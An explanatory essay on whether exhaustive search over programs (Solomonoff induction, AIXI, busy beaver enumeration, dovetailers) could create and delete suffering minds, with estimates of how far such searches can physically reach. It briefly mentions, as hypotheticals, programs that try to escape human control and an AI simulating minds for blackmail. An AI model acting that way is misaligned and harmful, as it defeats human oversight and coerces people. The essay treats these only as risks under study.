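# Whether exhaustive search over programs could create suffering minds, and whether running the smallest programs first limits the risk

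## What it means to search over programs, and why a program might matter morally

An exhaustive search over programs solves a problem by running every program in some language, up to some length. After running each program, the computer compares its output with the output the user wants. If the two differ, the computer deletes the program and runs the next. The user needs a way to test for a solution, but no insight into the problem. No one uses this method on hard problems, because the list of programs is far too long, but theorists of prediction have studied idealised versions of it since the 1960s.

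Programs might matter morally if running the right one is enough to produce experience. The list of all programs would then include some that produce beings that feel, and some of those beings would be in distress. A search that ran one of these programs would create the being, reject its output and delete it, without anyone intending this and probably without anyone noticing. Whether this could really happen depends as much on facts about programs as on facts about minds.

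### A language with eight programs

A program can be written in a fixed language as a string of 0s and 1s. Its program length is the number of bits in that string, and its runtime is the number of elementary steps it takes before it stops or is stopped.

Take a toy language in which every program has three bits. The machine holds one number, which starts at 1. The second and third bits are instructions: 0 means "double the number" and 1 means "add one to it". The first bit sets how often the machine carries out that pair of instructions. If it is 0, the machine does so once. If it is 1, the machine repeats the pair until a pair ends on a multiple of five. These are all the programs there are:

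| Program | What the machine does | Final number | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | doubles, doubles | 4 | 2 steps |
| 001 | doubles, adds one | 3 | 2 steps |
| 010 | adds one, doubles | 4 | 2 steps |
| 011 | adds one, adds one | 3 | 2 steps |
| 100 | repeats: double, double | none | never stops |
| 101 | repeats: double, add one | 15 | 6 steps |
| 110 | repeats: add one, double | 10 | 4 steps |
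| 111 | repeats: add one, add one | 5 | 4 steps |

Suppose the task is to produce the number 15. An exhaustive search rejects the first four programs and then gets stuck on program 100, which goes through 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on. Every number in that series ends in 4 or 6, so none is a multiple of five. The usual solution is a step cap, a fixed limit on how many steps each program can run. With a cap of ten steps, the search abandons program 100 and finds its answer in the next program.

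A program's length does not determine its runtime. All eight three-bit programs are equally short, but one of them runs forever. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so there are about a million programs of twenty bits and about 1.3 × 10^30 of a hundred bits.

Unlike the toy language, which can express almost nothing, a Turing-complete language can express every computation that any computer can perform, given enough time and memory. Such a language can be simple. The machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 has only a tape of symbols and a head that moves along it, reading and changing one symbol at a time. If a computation can simulate a human brain, then every Turing-complete language has a program that does so, and an exhaustive search that goes on long enough will run that program.

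### The argument in four premises

Alex Altair (2012) argued in *Computation Hazards*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, that a larger computation is more likely to do harm, because large computations tend to run many different algorithms and many algorithms are harmful to run. Altair had several harms in mind, including programs that try to escape human control. For suffering alone, the argument needs four premises.

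1. Some programs, when a computer runs them, produce a moral patient, that is, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. This depends on whether computation can produce experience at all and, if it can, on how simple the computation may be.
2. Some of those moral patients suffer. The question here is what a program needs beyond bare experience, and whether some kinds of search, such as simulated evolution, favour programs that have it.
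3. A large enough exhaustive search runs programs that produce suffering. What matters is how long the shortest such program is, how many steps it needs, and how far the search gets before it succeeds or exhausts its hardware. The main safeguards apply here: running shorter programs first, using a language that is not Turing-complete, or checking each program before running it.
4. Running those programs does harm. This turns on how much a being counts if it exists only for a short stretch of one search.

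It follows that a large enough exhaustive search does harm, though Altair thought it intuitively clear that none of the 256 eight-bit programs could be a hazard. If harmful programs are common enough, even a search that runs only a very large random sample will include some. A commenter under the post replied that no computer one could build from the matter in the solar system would get far enough through the list to simulate anything sentient for long, with the possible exception of a small program that runs for a very long time before it stops. Altair conceded that searches through most programs were unrealistic and of mainly philosophical interest.

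Neither of them knew the length of the shortest program that can suffer, though knowing it would settle the matter. Altair admitted having no idea how small a program with moral status could be.

### Whether running a program can be enough

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for conscious experience, whatever the hardware. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept a view of this kind in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They hold that a silicon processor could be conscious if it implemented the right structures and processes, and that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

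The best argument for the view is a thought experiment that the philosopher David Chalmers devised and that Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley develop in *Digital Suffering* (2022). A woman looks at a red apple while surgeons replace her neurons, one after another, with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Suppose that once her whole brain is silicon, the apple looks green to her. Then the colour must have flipped between two neighbouring stages that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain. If the surgeons switched her back and forth between those stages, her experience would flicker between red and green. Yet because both stages handle signals in the same way, she would keep reporting that she saw a red apple and that nothing strange was happening. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could fail to notice so large a change. If they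 are right, any experiences the silicon brain has are much like those of the original.

Saad and Bradley point out that this argument establishes a weaker claim than functionalism. It covers only systems that a normal human being could be turned into through a series of small replacements, each preserving how the system works. Their counterexample is an antimatter copy of a person. The copy would process signals just as she does, but the argument does not apply to it, because matter and antimatter annihilate each other and so nobody could swap its parts for hers.

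This gap is serious for exhaustive search because the programs it reaches early are very short, and no such series leads from a human brain to an eighty-bit program unless the program runs long enough to build something brain-like. Anyone who thinks the short program itself could suffer has to accept the general claim that experience accompanies the right computation wherever it occurs, and needs a view about which computations are right. That question is open. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, count exceedingly simple systems as conscious to some degree, but hold that significant consciousness takes significant computation and complexity. If functionalism is true, some programs do produce moral patients, including a faithful brain emulation, and the dispute is then about how small such a program can be.

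The main rival is biological naturalism, which the American philosopher John Searle developed. On this view, neurons cause consciousness through their physical workings, much as the stomach causes digestion, and a digital computer can at most simulate consciousness. Samuel Iglesias defended the view in a student prize essay at Oxford in 2023. He argues that a program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols, so anything that follows the rules runs the program, even a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, an example he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It is hard to believe that moving the stones in the right order would create pain. A computer that models digestion also digests nothing, which gives us reason to doubt that a computer that models the brain would feel anything.

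Iglesias allows that an artificial brain could be conscious if it reproduced the physical causes of consciousness, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without living tissue. A naturalist can therefore accept that the silicon brain in the replacement story is conscious, because its chips do physically what the neurons did, and still deny that software on an ordinary processor feels anything.

If biological naturalism is true, no search on a digital computer can produce a moral patient, and no safeguard is needed. But Iglesias grants that we don't yet know the mechanism by which the brain produces consciousness, and without knowing it nobody can show that a computer lacks it. Much of his essay relies on the awkward consequences of the opposite view, which would rule out useful simulations that contain people and might oblige humanity to devote its resources to vast numbers of blissful digital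 minds. These consequences are reasons to hope that programs feel nothing, but they don't settle whether that is true. Anyone who thinks functionalism is even moderately likely still has to consider which programs a search would run.

### Consciousness, suffering and personhood

Writers on this subject often speak of "people" inside a computer, which conflates consciousness, suffering and personhood, though a search could produce them separately. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. It suffers if it has experiences that are bad for it. Saad and Bradley add that pain can occur without suffering, since people who enjoy very spicy food seek out a mild pain that is part of a pleasure. Personhood requires more than consciousness or suffering, on most accounts some awareness of oneself as a continuing individual, so few would call a mouse a person even though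 it suffers in a trap.

Consciousness can also occur without suffering. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, describes a hypothetical in which the most efficient program for allocating a computer's memory is conscious but cannot feel pleasure or pain. A system that often replaced such programs would end many conscious lives without causing suffering. The article treats this as a lesser catastrophe that many people would still want to avoid.

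An exhaustive search could therefore do harm in two ways. It could run a program that has bad experiences, whether or not that program is a person. It could also delete a being that has an interest in continuing to exist, even if that being never suffers. Capping the number of steps each program runs would reduce the first harm by shortening any bad experiences, but worsen the second by ending lives early. If a very small program can be harmed in either way, the first is more likely, because the capacity to feel bad plausibly requires less complexity than a conception of one's own future.

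### From models of people to blind search

The idea grew out of a worry about AI systems that model human beings. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI trying to predict people as accurately as possible may build models so detailed that they are people themselves. Such a system might go through trillions of hypotheses about its programmers, "models that are actually people, who die when they are disproven". He proposed looking for a test that could certify some programs as definitely not people, but said he had no useful one. In *Can't Unbirth a Child*, published the next day, he added that a designer can always make a nonsentient program sentient later but can't undo the creation of a sentient being.

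Nick Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for moral harm done to minds inside a computation. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the passage, gives his example of an AI that creates simulated humans to learn about human psychology and then destroys them. An AI might also simulate minds for blackmail, or to make beings outside the computer unsure whether they are simulations themselves. Unlike most other dangers of AI, mind crime does not depend on anything the AI does in the outside world.

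Arbital lists four usual sources:

- Models of humans, where the best prediction of a person comes from a simulation detailed enough to be a person.
- Models of civilisations, where an AI works out in detail what distant aliens are like, perhaps because it suspects that they are simulating it.
- Subsystems, where an efficient component of the AI happens to be conscious, as with the memory allocator.
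- Self-models, where an AI that is considering changes to itself runs and discards many possible versions.

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) later included mind crime in a broader study of suffering risks, which are outcomes that would involve vastly more suffering than all that has occurred on Earth so far. By 2025 the term was being used more broadly. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* applies it to the abuse and exploitation of digital minds in general.

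Saad and Bradley (2022) call this the problem of digital suffering and argue that it is urgent for three reasons. Conscious digital systems may arrive before long. Their suffering could exceed all the suffering in the history of life, because there could be very many of them, they could have more experiences in less time, or they could suffer in ways worse than any animal can. And we can learn almost nothing with present methods about what such a system feels. Saad and Bradley propose that developers build an advanced digital system only if gradual replacement could connect it to a normal human, and only if someone monitors it and keeps it out of the states that accompany suffering in humans.

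A blind search through advanced programs would break that rule almost at once, since hardly any of them would have a human-like organisation. But the rule doesn't cover simple systems, such as pocket calculators. Saad and Bradley don't specify where "advanced" begins, but the short programs at the start of a search would count as simple under any likely definition.

Nearly all of this literature concerns systems whose purpose gives them a reason to produce something mind-like. An AI designed to predict a person looks for programs that resemble a person, so it will tend to find them even if they are extremely rare among all programs. Blind enumeration has no such purpose, so its chance of running a suffering program depends only on how such programs are spread through the list and how much of the list it covers. This is why Arbital mentions Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction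 that considers every program consistent with the data, only as an unrealistic example. A designer can tell a predictive AI to predict the weather and not to model people, but that remedy isn't available for blind enumeration, which runs every program regardless of subject.

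## Solomonoff induction: testing every hypothesis by running it

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an ideal method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data, runs the programs, and discards any whose output contradicts the data. It keeps every program that fits, because each one contributes to the prediction, whereas a search for the number 15 can stop at the first program that produces it.

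### How the method makes a prediction

The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and each program prints such a string. Before any data arrive, each program has a weight of 2^(-length), which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The weights must not add up to more than 1, so the method uses a language in which no program is the beginning of a longer one.

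Suppose the data so far are 010101, and consider three programs:

| What the program prints | Length | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 forever | 6 bits | 1/64 | wrong at the second bit |
| 01 over and over | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | fits, and prints 0 next |
| 010101, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | fits, and prints 1 next |

The program that prints only 0s starts with the most weight but drops out at once. If the other two were the only survivors, the alternating program would have 16/17 of the remaining weight, and the method would give a 0 next a probability of about 94%. If a 1 came instead, the alternating program would drop out too.

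The full method does the same sum over all programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the general rule, in which x stands for the data so far:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length) over all programs whose output begins with x

probability that the next bit is 0 = M(x0) / M(x)

A program's weight depends only on its length. Its runtime makes no difference, and neither does anything that happens inside it before it prints.

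Theorists value the method for its accuracy. A prediction's loss can be measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came, so a 50% guess loses one bit and a confident correct prediction loses almost nothing. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves that a weighted mixture of predictors never loses more in total than any one predictor in it, plus a constant that depends on that predictor's weight. With weights of 2^(-length), the constant is the predictor's length in bits. If a 500-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, a mixture that includes it with these weights will lose at most 500 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

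A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A translator can turn programs in one Turing-complete language into programs in another, so switching languages adds at most the length of the translator. But Sterkenburg warns that, for any given sequence, the right choice of language can make the difference in length as large as we like. A language with a built-in instruction for simulating a mouse in a trap could express that simulation in a few bits.

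### Why no computer can carry it out

There are infinitely many programs, but a user could ignore the very long ones because they have so little weight. The main obstacle is programs that run without printing. Suppose an eight-bit program has run for a billion steps and printed nothing. It might start to print exactly the right data at the next step, in which case its weight of 1/256 would dominate the prediction, or it might never print anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop, and the same holds for which programs will print another bit.

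The estimate of M(x) can only rise as one runs more programs for longer and finds more that fit. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates and can rise or fall, so the user never knows how close it is to the true value.

No algorithm, however clever, can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence of bits that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program computes the predictor's prediction and outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. Solomonoff induction learns every sequence that a program can generate, so no computer can run it.

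A commenter under *Computation Hazards* objected on these grounds that Solomonoff induction is not a computation at all. Strictly speaking, this is right, so Solomonoff induction itself can't harm anyone. The moral question is about versions that a computer can run, which limit program length and the number of steps.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) extends the method to an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI treats programs as hypotheses about its environment, gives them the same kind of weights, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, keeps only programs of up to l bits that it proves do not overestimate their own reward. Each turn, it runs each of these programs for at most t steps and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

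Researchers today mostly use these methods as ideals to compare real systems against. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper limit on a formal measure of intelligence, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* makes the comparison in its title. Such a comparison doesn't show that a language model works through a list of programs, because, as Sterkenburg points out, any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction if one picks the right language and limits. The worry about blind search applies only to systems that enumerate programs and run them.

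### Creating universes and killing minds

Hutter set the question of consciousness aside, calling it "philosophically highly interesting but practically unimportant" for AI. Others noticed that if running a program can create a being that feels, testing hypotheses by running them can do moral harm.

In *Dreams of AIXI* (2010), a LessWrong post, Jacob Cannell imagined a computer with unlimited power that searches for programs able to reproduce everything humanity has observed. Cannell wrote that running the search would have the side effect of "actually creating all such universes". The shortest such program might state the laws of physics and a starting condition, then compute everything that followed, including the observers.

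Cannell argued that we probably live in a simulation, and the ethics of simulating people came up only in the comments. One reader wanted the first powerful AI to avoid simulating people until it could establish that doing so was right, fearing it would otherwise create "a billion hellworlds" when it first tried to improve things. Cannell replied that an accurate simulation of our world would resemble a history that happens anyway in some branch of the multiverse, so running it was not clearly wrong. He added that evolution would eventually eliminate any ethics that forbade such simulations, which he considered necessary for very high intelligence. Even if that forecast is right, it has no bearing on whether the simulations would be wrong.

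Altair's *Computation Hazards* generalized the concern. It divides worrying computations into those that run most programs and those that are especially likely to run harmful ones, such as an AI that models people. Solomonoff induction is the main example of the first kind. Taken literally, it runs every program, so it causes every kind of harm that running a program can cause.

Altair thought such computations might also occur where nobody meant to search through programs. For example, engineers might measure a supercomputer's power by having it try every possible strategy in a game. If the game's rules are Turing-complete, the test would eventually simulate every program. A commenter who had written game-playing software replied that this requires an unlimited board, and that only trivial machines can be built on a standard chess or Go board.

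Max Kaye's *SI murders people. a lot* (2020) is about killing rather than suffering. It argues that if a program can be a mind and turning it off kills it, Solomonoff induction would kill a vast number of minds before it found a good answer. Admirers of the method sometimes argue that it never needs a program longer than a capable mind, since people can solve problems and make predictions, and a program can emulate a person. Kaye's objection is that the method would run simpler minds first, because their programs are shorter. A baby's brain, for example, is more generic than an adult's and so takes less space to describe. The method would turn these simpler minds off when they didn't fit the data.

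Nobody knows how long the shortest program that produces a mind is, so nobody can tell when a search is about to reach one. This weakens the reply, which Kaye expected, that shorter, mindless programs would solve the problem first. For some tasks, the shortest solution might be a mind plus an English description of the task. Kaye did not think such a future likely, and offered the argument mainly as a challenge to the method's admirers.

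The argument assumes that a mind would run long enough to start thinking before the method discards it. That depends on when the program prints, because Solomonoff induction discards a program at its first wrong bit. If a program's output is unrelated to the data, each bit has about an even chance of being wrong, so the program will rarely get past the first dozen. A mind that prints early might therefore have no time to think. If a program thinks for a long time before it prints anything, the ideal method would not discard it during that time, because it hasn't contradicted the data. In a version that a computer can run, the step cap would end it.

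### How far an exhaustive search could get

Nobody knows how small a program with moral status can be, but the number of programs a search could run is easy to calculate.

There are 2^(n+1) − 2 strings of between 1 and n bits, which for 60 bits comes to about 2.3 × 10^18. Suppose every string counts as a program, the step cap is 1,000, and the machine performs 10^18 steps a second, which is roughly the rate at which the fastest supercomputers do arithmetic. The search then takes the following times:

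| Longest program | Number of programs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 2.3 × 10^18 | 38 minutes |
| 70 bits | 2.4 × 10^21 | 27 days |
| 80 bits | 2.4 × 10^24 | 77 years |
| 90 bits | 2.5 × 10^27 | 78,000 years |
| 100 bits | 2.5 × 10^30 | 80 million years |

A computer normally uses eight bits to store a letter, so a 100-bit program takes up about as much space as a twelve-letter word.

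A cap of 1,000 steps is also very low for anything like a mind. Each time the search doubles the cap, the longest programs it can cover in a given time get one bit shorter. With a cap of 10^18 steps, it could cover only programs of up to about 10 bits in the 38 minutes that previously covered every program of up to 60 bits.

Faster computers would let the search reach only slightly longer programs. A system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. Even at one operation per program, an exhaustive search would use up that total just before reaching programs of 400 bits, the length of a fifty-character sentence. At 1,000 operations per program, it would stop about ten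 bits earlier.

Lloyd's figure is rough, but a tenfold error would move the limit by only about three bits. The figure grows with the square of the universe's age, so by Lloyd's formula a search in a universe twice as old could reach programs two bits longer. For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations. If each step takes one operation, that would have been enough to run every program of up to about 93 bits for 1,000 steps.

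These numbers support an objection that readers raised under both LessWrong posts. Under *Dreams of AIXI*, a commenter argued that our universe is too small and too young for a brute-force search to reach a program for a whole universe, or even to simulate every possible star. Under *Computation Hazards*, another was fairly sure that no conceivable computer could reach numbers like 10^10000, and saw no need to worry about moral problems that arise only at that scale. The same commenter doubted that brute force could reach even 10^1000 with an entire galaxy turned into a computer. Lloyd's estimate supports this doubt, since even the observable universe falls short of 10^1000 operations by a factor of 10^880.

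The programs that most obviously contain minds are far too long for an exhaustive search to reach. In the discussion of his post, Cannell estimated that the connections of a human brain hold about 10^15 bits of information. A program that listed those connections one by one would be trillions of times longer than the longest program the search could reach. Kaye's example of the baby suggests that some minds may have much shorter descriptions, but those descriptions would have to be trillions of times shorter for the search to reach them.

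A program for a universe might be short, since the laws of physics may be simple, but its runtime would still be an obstacle. Lloyd's 10^120 operations are also the minimum that a quantum computer would need to simulate the history of the universe accurately. A computer inside our universe therefore could not finish simulating even one of the universes in Cannell's search unless it left out most of the detail.

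Cannell corrected the objection by noting that the search needs little memory, because the computer can erase each program before it loads the next, but that the time required grows extremely fast. He agreed that no highly intelligent system would use AIXI in its pure form, and expected such systems to rely on far more efficient approximations. Hutter had likewise written that direct use of AIXItl was possible, at best, for toy problems. Cannell thus largely conceded the point about blind search. If an efficient system simulates people, it does so because they are relevant to its task, so it falls into Altair's category of computations that are especially likely to run harmful programs.

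The remaining worry about exhaustive search concerns short programs. A search with a low limit on steps could do harm only if some program shorter than about 100 bits can suffer within a brief run. If the whole universe were the computer, the threshold would be 400 bits. Short programs that run for a very long time are a separate possibility.

### Whether a random sample would be enough

A large random sample of programs could include harmful ones, so a search could do harm without being exhaustive. Altair's examples of such sampling are simulated evolution, which gets no information about what a program does until it evaluates the result, and methods that estimate the outcome of a huge computation from random samples. Evolution samples randomly only at the start, because selection soon makes the programs far from random.

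The expected number of harmful programs in a sample is the size of the sample multiplied by the fraction of programs that are harmful. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second and gives each program 1,000 steps can run about 3.2 × 10^22 programs in a year, so it would run one harmful program on average if one in 3.2 × 10^22 were harmful. If the harm takes a million steps to occur, the machine can run only a thousandth as many programs, and the fraction must be a thousand times larger to give the same average. An average of one still leaves a 37% chance of running no harmful programs. For a 99% chance of running at least one, the sample must be 4.6 times as large.

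How demanding this is depends on the lengths of the harmful programs. Suppose the computer writes each program by flipping coins. The chance of getting a particular program is then 2^(-length), the same as its weight in Solomonoff induction, and the fraction that matters is the total weight of all harmful programs. One in 3.2 × 10^22 is about 2^(-75). Any of the following would be enough:

- one harmful program of 75 bits
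- about 34 million harmful programs of 100 bits
- 2^925 harmful programs of 1,000 bits, or about one in every 4 × 10^22 strings of that length.

If there is only one short harmful program, sampling is no better than enumeration at finding it. But if enough 1,000-bit programs are harmful, sampling can find some of them, even though no exhaustive search will ever reach programs that long.

Nobody has measured this fraction. Each bit that must have a particular value in a harmful program halves it. If every harmful program has to contain the same 100 bits in the same place, a year's sample will almost certainly miss them. If there are very many ways to build something that suffers, the fraction could be much larger. Altair thought that if harmful programs were rare, even a large computation would be unlikely to find one without guidance.

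One commenter took the opposite view, that sentience comes in degrees and almost every system has some. Nearly all programs would then be at least slightly sentient, and any search would run some of them, though many would produce less sentience in a thousand years than a human does in a microsecond. Altair was not troubled by amounts that small, and would not care about simulating rocks even if they had a sentience of 0.001.

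## The busy beaver search and the universal dovetailer: small programs with very long runs

Physical limits prevent an exhaustive search from reaching long programs, but they don't stop it from running a short program for a very long time. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó posed a version of the question of how long a short program can run before it stops, known as the busy beaver problem. People have since answered it for the smallest programs by searching through all of them.

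The programs are Turing machines that start on a tape of 0s. Apart from the tape, a machine's only memory is its current state, one of a small fixed set. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table specifies whether the machine stops or writes a symbol, moves one square and enters a new state. The busy beaver number S(n) is the longest run of any n-state machine that eventually stops.

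S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but they could not prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge, most of whose contributors had no academic post, proved it, so S(5) is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

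### How the search covered every five-state machine

The table of a five-state machine has ten entries, one for each pair of state and symbol. Each entry has 21 possible values, so there are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, machines. The collaboration avoided checking most of them individually by filling in each table only as the machine used it. The search starts a machine with an empty table. Whenever the machine reaches a blank entry, the search makes a copy for each way of filling it in. For example, if the first entry moves the machine right and keeps it in the same state, the machine will move right forever and never use the other nine entries, so one short argument covers all 794 billion machines that share that first entry. The search also keeps only one machine from each group that differs only in the names of the states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

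About 48 million of these stop. The hard part was proving that the other 133 million never do. Most of them repeat the same sequence of moves forever, sometimes shifting along the tape. For most of the rest, the collaboration looked for a set of situations that contains the machine's starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. Program 100 in the toy language is a simple example. Once its number ends in 4 or 6, it still ends in 4 or 6 after each further pair of doublings, so it never reaches a multiple of five.

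| How the proof settled the machine | Number of machines |
|---|---|
| It stopped early or fell into a loop | 175,373,810 |
| It could never leave a set of situations without a stop | 6,011,759 |
| It stopped after a longer run | 183 |
| It had the same behaviour as a machine already settled | 24 |
| It needed a proof of its own | 13 |

One of the last 13 machines, Skelet #1, falls into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. No computer could have run it that far one step at a time, so contributors had to prove mathematically that it loops.

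The collaboration wrote the whole argument in Coq, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Coq also enumerated the machines and applied the tests, so readers don't have to take it on trust that none were missed. The check took about 13 hours on a laptop at first, and later about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

This is a real exhaustive search, but it involved little computing by the standards of the previous section. If all 181 million machines had run for 47,176,870 steps, the total would have been less than 10^16 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would finish in about a hundredth of a second.

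### Six states and a second search

Picking out one five-state machine from the full list takes about 44 bits. Picking out a six-state machine takes about 56 bits, the space a computer uses for seven letters. Those 12 extra bits raise the longest known run before halting from 47 million steps to a number too large to write out in digits.

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page that the bbchallenge community maintains, gives the current lower bound, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025:

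S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10). The bound is built from three towers. The first has eight 10s, the second has as many 10s as the value of the first, and the third has as many 10s as the value of the second. The champion runs for more steps than the value of the third tower. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled explaining an earlier and far smaller bound to a journalist by saying that that many grains of sand would fill about that many copies of the observable universe. This is accurate because dividing such a number by the number of grains that would fill one universe barely changes it.

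The six-state case may never be settled. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,094 of the about 33 billion enumerated six-state machines remained undecided in August 2026. People don't have to run a machine until it stops if they can prove what it will do. According to BusyBeaverWiki's community newsletter, *TMBR* (2025), a group had already enumerated the seven-state machines by July 2025 and had fewer than 86 million left to decide. A commenter under *Computation Hazards* had argued that a brute-force search would never reach the seven-state machines. That is right if the search has to run each machine until it stops, because it could not finish running even the six-state champion.

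Stephen Wolfram has searched smaller machines to find out which functions they compute and how quickly. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), he gave each machine a whole number in binary as its input and read the number left on the tape as its output. There are 16 machines with one state and 4,096 with two. The two-state machines compute 350 different functions, and 2,017 of these machines stop on every input.

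Among those 2,017, the two slowest take up to 2^(n+2) − 3 steps on an input of n binary digits, which is 4,093 steps for ten digits. They work through a long count on the tape and then return the input unchanged, which another two-state machine does in one step. In this collection, every machine whose runtime grows exponentially computes something almost as trivial.

### Why no formula limits the runtime

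The jump from five states to six reflects how S(n) grows in general. No formula that a computer can evaluate gives an upper limit on S(n) for every n. If one did, we could find out whether any n-state machine ever stops by working out the limit and running the machine for that many steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. But Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether a machine stops. Dos Santos and colleagues note that the busy beaver numbers eventually outgrow every sequence a computer can calculate, including towers of powers.

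Limiting a program's length therefore puts no practical limit on how much work it does. A six-state machine is under 60 bits and can outlast any physical computer, so a designer can't assume that programs under 60 bits do too little to matter morally.

A short program can also do meaningful work during a long run. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers one by one and stops only if it finds an exception. Specifying this machine among all 25-state machines takes about 333 bits, within the 400 bits that a computer made from the whole universe could cover.

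### The universal dovetailer

A universal dovetailer is a short program that runs all the others. It needs no step cap, because it switches between programs and so can't get stuck on one that never stops. In each round, it runs one more step of every program it has already started, then runs the first step of a new one.

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Total steps so far |
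|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | | 1 |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | | 3 |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | | 6 |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | 10 |

In the toy language, the program that produces 15 is sixth on the list and takes six steps. The dovetailer starts it in round 6 and finishes it in round 11, while the endless program just before it is still running. With an infinite list, every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

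The dovetailer can take a very long time to reach a given program. Program number k gets its first step in round k, and r rounds take r(r+1)/2 steps if no program stops. A 100-bit program halfway through the programs of that length is number 1.9 × 10^30 on the list, so the dovetailer runs about 1.8 × 10^60 steps in total before that program has had 1,000. At 10^18 steps a second, that takes about 6 × 10^34 years. A search that gives every program up to 100 bits exactly 1,000 steps would take 80 million years. The dovetailer takes longer because it keeps running the programs earlier on the list. By the time it reaches the 100-bit program, every program of up to 60 bits that hasn't stopped has had more than 10^30 steps.

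The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to whole universes. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he points out that a collection can be much easier to describe than the things in it. Most real numbers have no finite description, yet a program that computes the opening digits of all of them is easy to write. Similarly, one program can compute every computable universe, including those whose own programs are far longer.

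Schmidhuber's schedule favours short programs and is much faster than the one in the table. It produces each universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe would on its own, apart from a constant factor, which can be huge. If each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, a 100-bit program gets about one step in every 1.3 × 10^30, so the schedule has to run about 1.3 × 10^33 steps in total to complete that program's first 1,000.

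If running some program is enough to produce suffering, a dovetailer will eventually produce that suffering. A programmer could write a dovetailer in a page or two of an ordinary language, and in a compact language it probably takes a few hundred bits. So the shortest program that ever leads to suffering can't be longer than the dovetailer, however long a description of a mind has to be.

The dovetailer adds little to the danger of a real search. Suppose the simplest mind takes a million-bit program. A search that runs a dovetailer still has to wait for it to reach programs of that length, which is as hopeless as reaching them directly. A short program could be dangerous in practice only if it reached a mind faster than by trying every program.

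### Small rules that can host any computation

One possible route is a simple world in which complicated things develop. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. It consists of a grid of squares, each alive or dead, and the whole grid changes at once according to two rules:

- A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
- A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

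Rule 110 is simpler still. It has a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Starting from a single 1, with 0s everywhere else, the next rows are 11, 111, 1101 and 11111.

The Game of Life and Rule 110 are both Turing-complete. Conway and his colleagues showed how to build a computer out of patterns in the Game of Life, and Matthew Cook published a proof for Rule 110 in 2004. If a computation can be a mind, some starting pattern in each system produces one.

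But the starting pattern counts toward the length of the program. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016), Aaronson observes that the smallest machines able to simulate any other machine move nearly all the complexity into the input. Likewise, Rule 110 takes only eight bits to specify, but a starting pattern that made it simulate a brain would have to contain a description of the brain. If that pattern were a million bits long, the program would be about a million bits long too, so Altair's judgement that no eight-bit program could be a hazard still holds.

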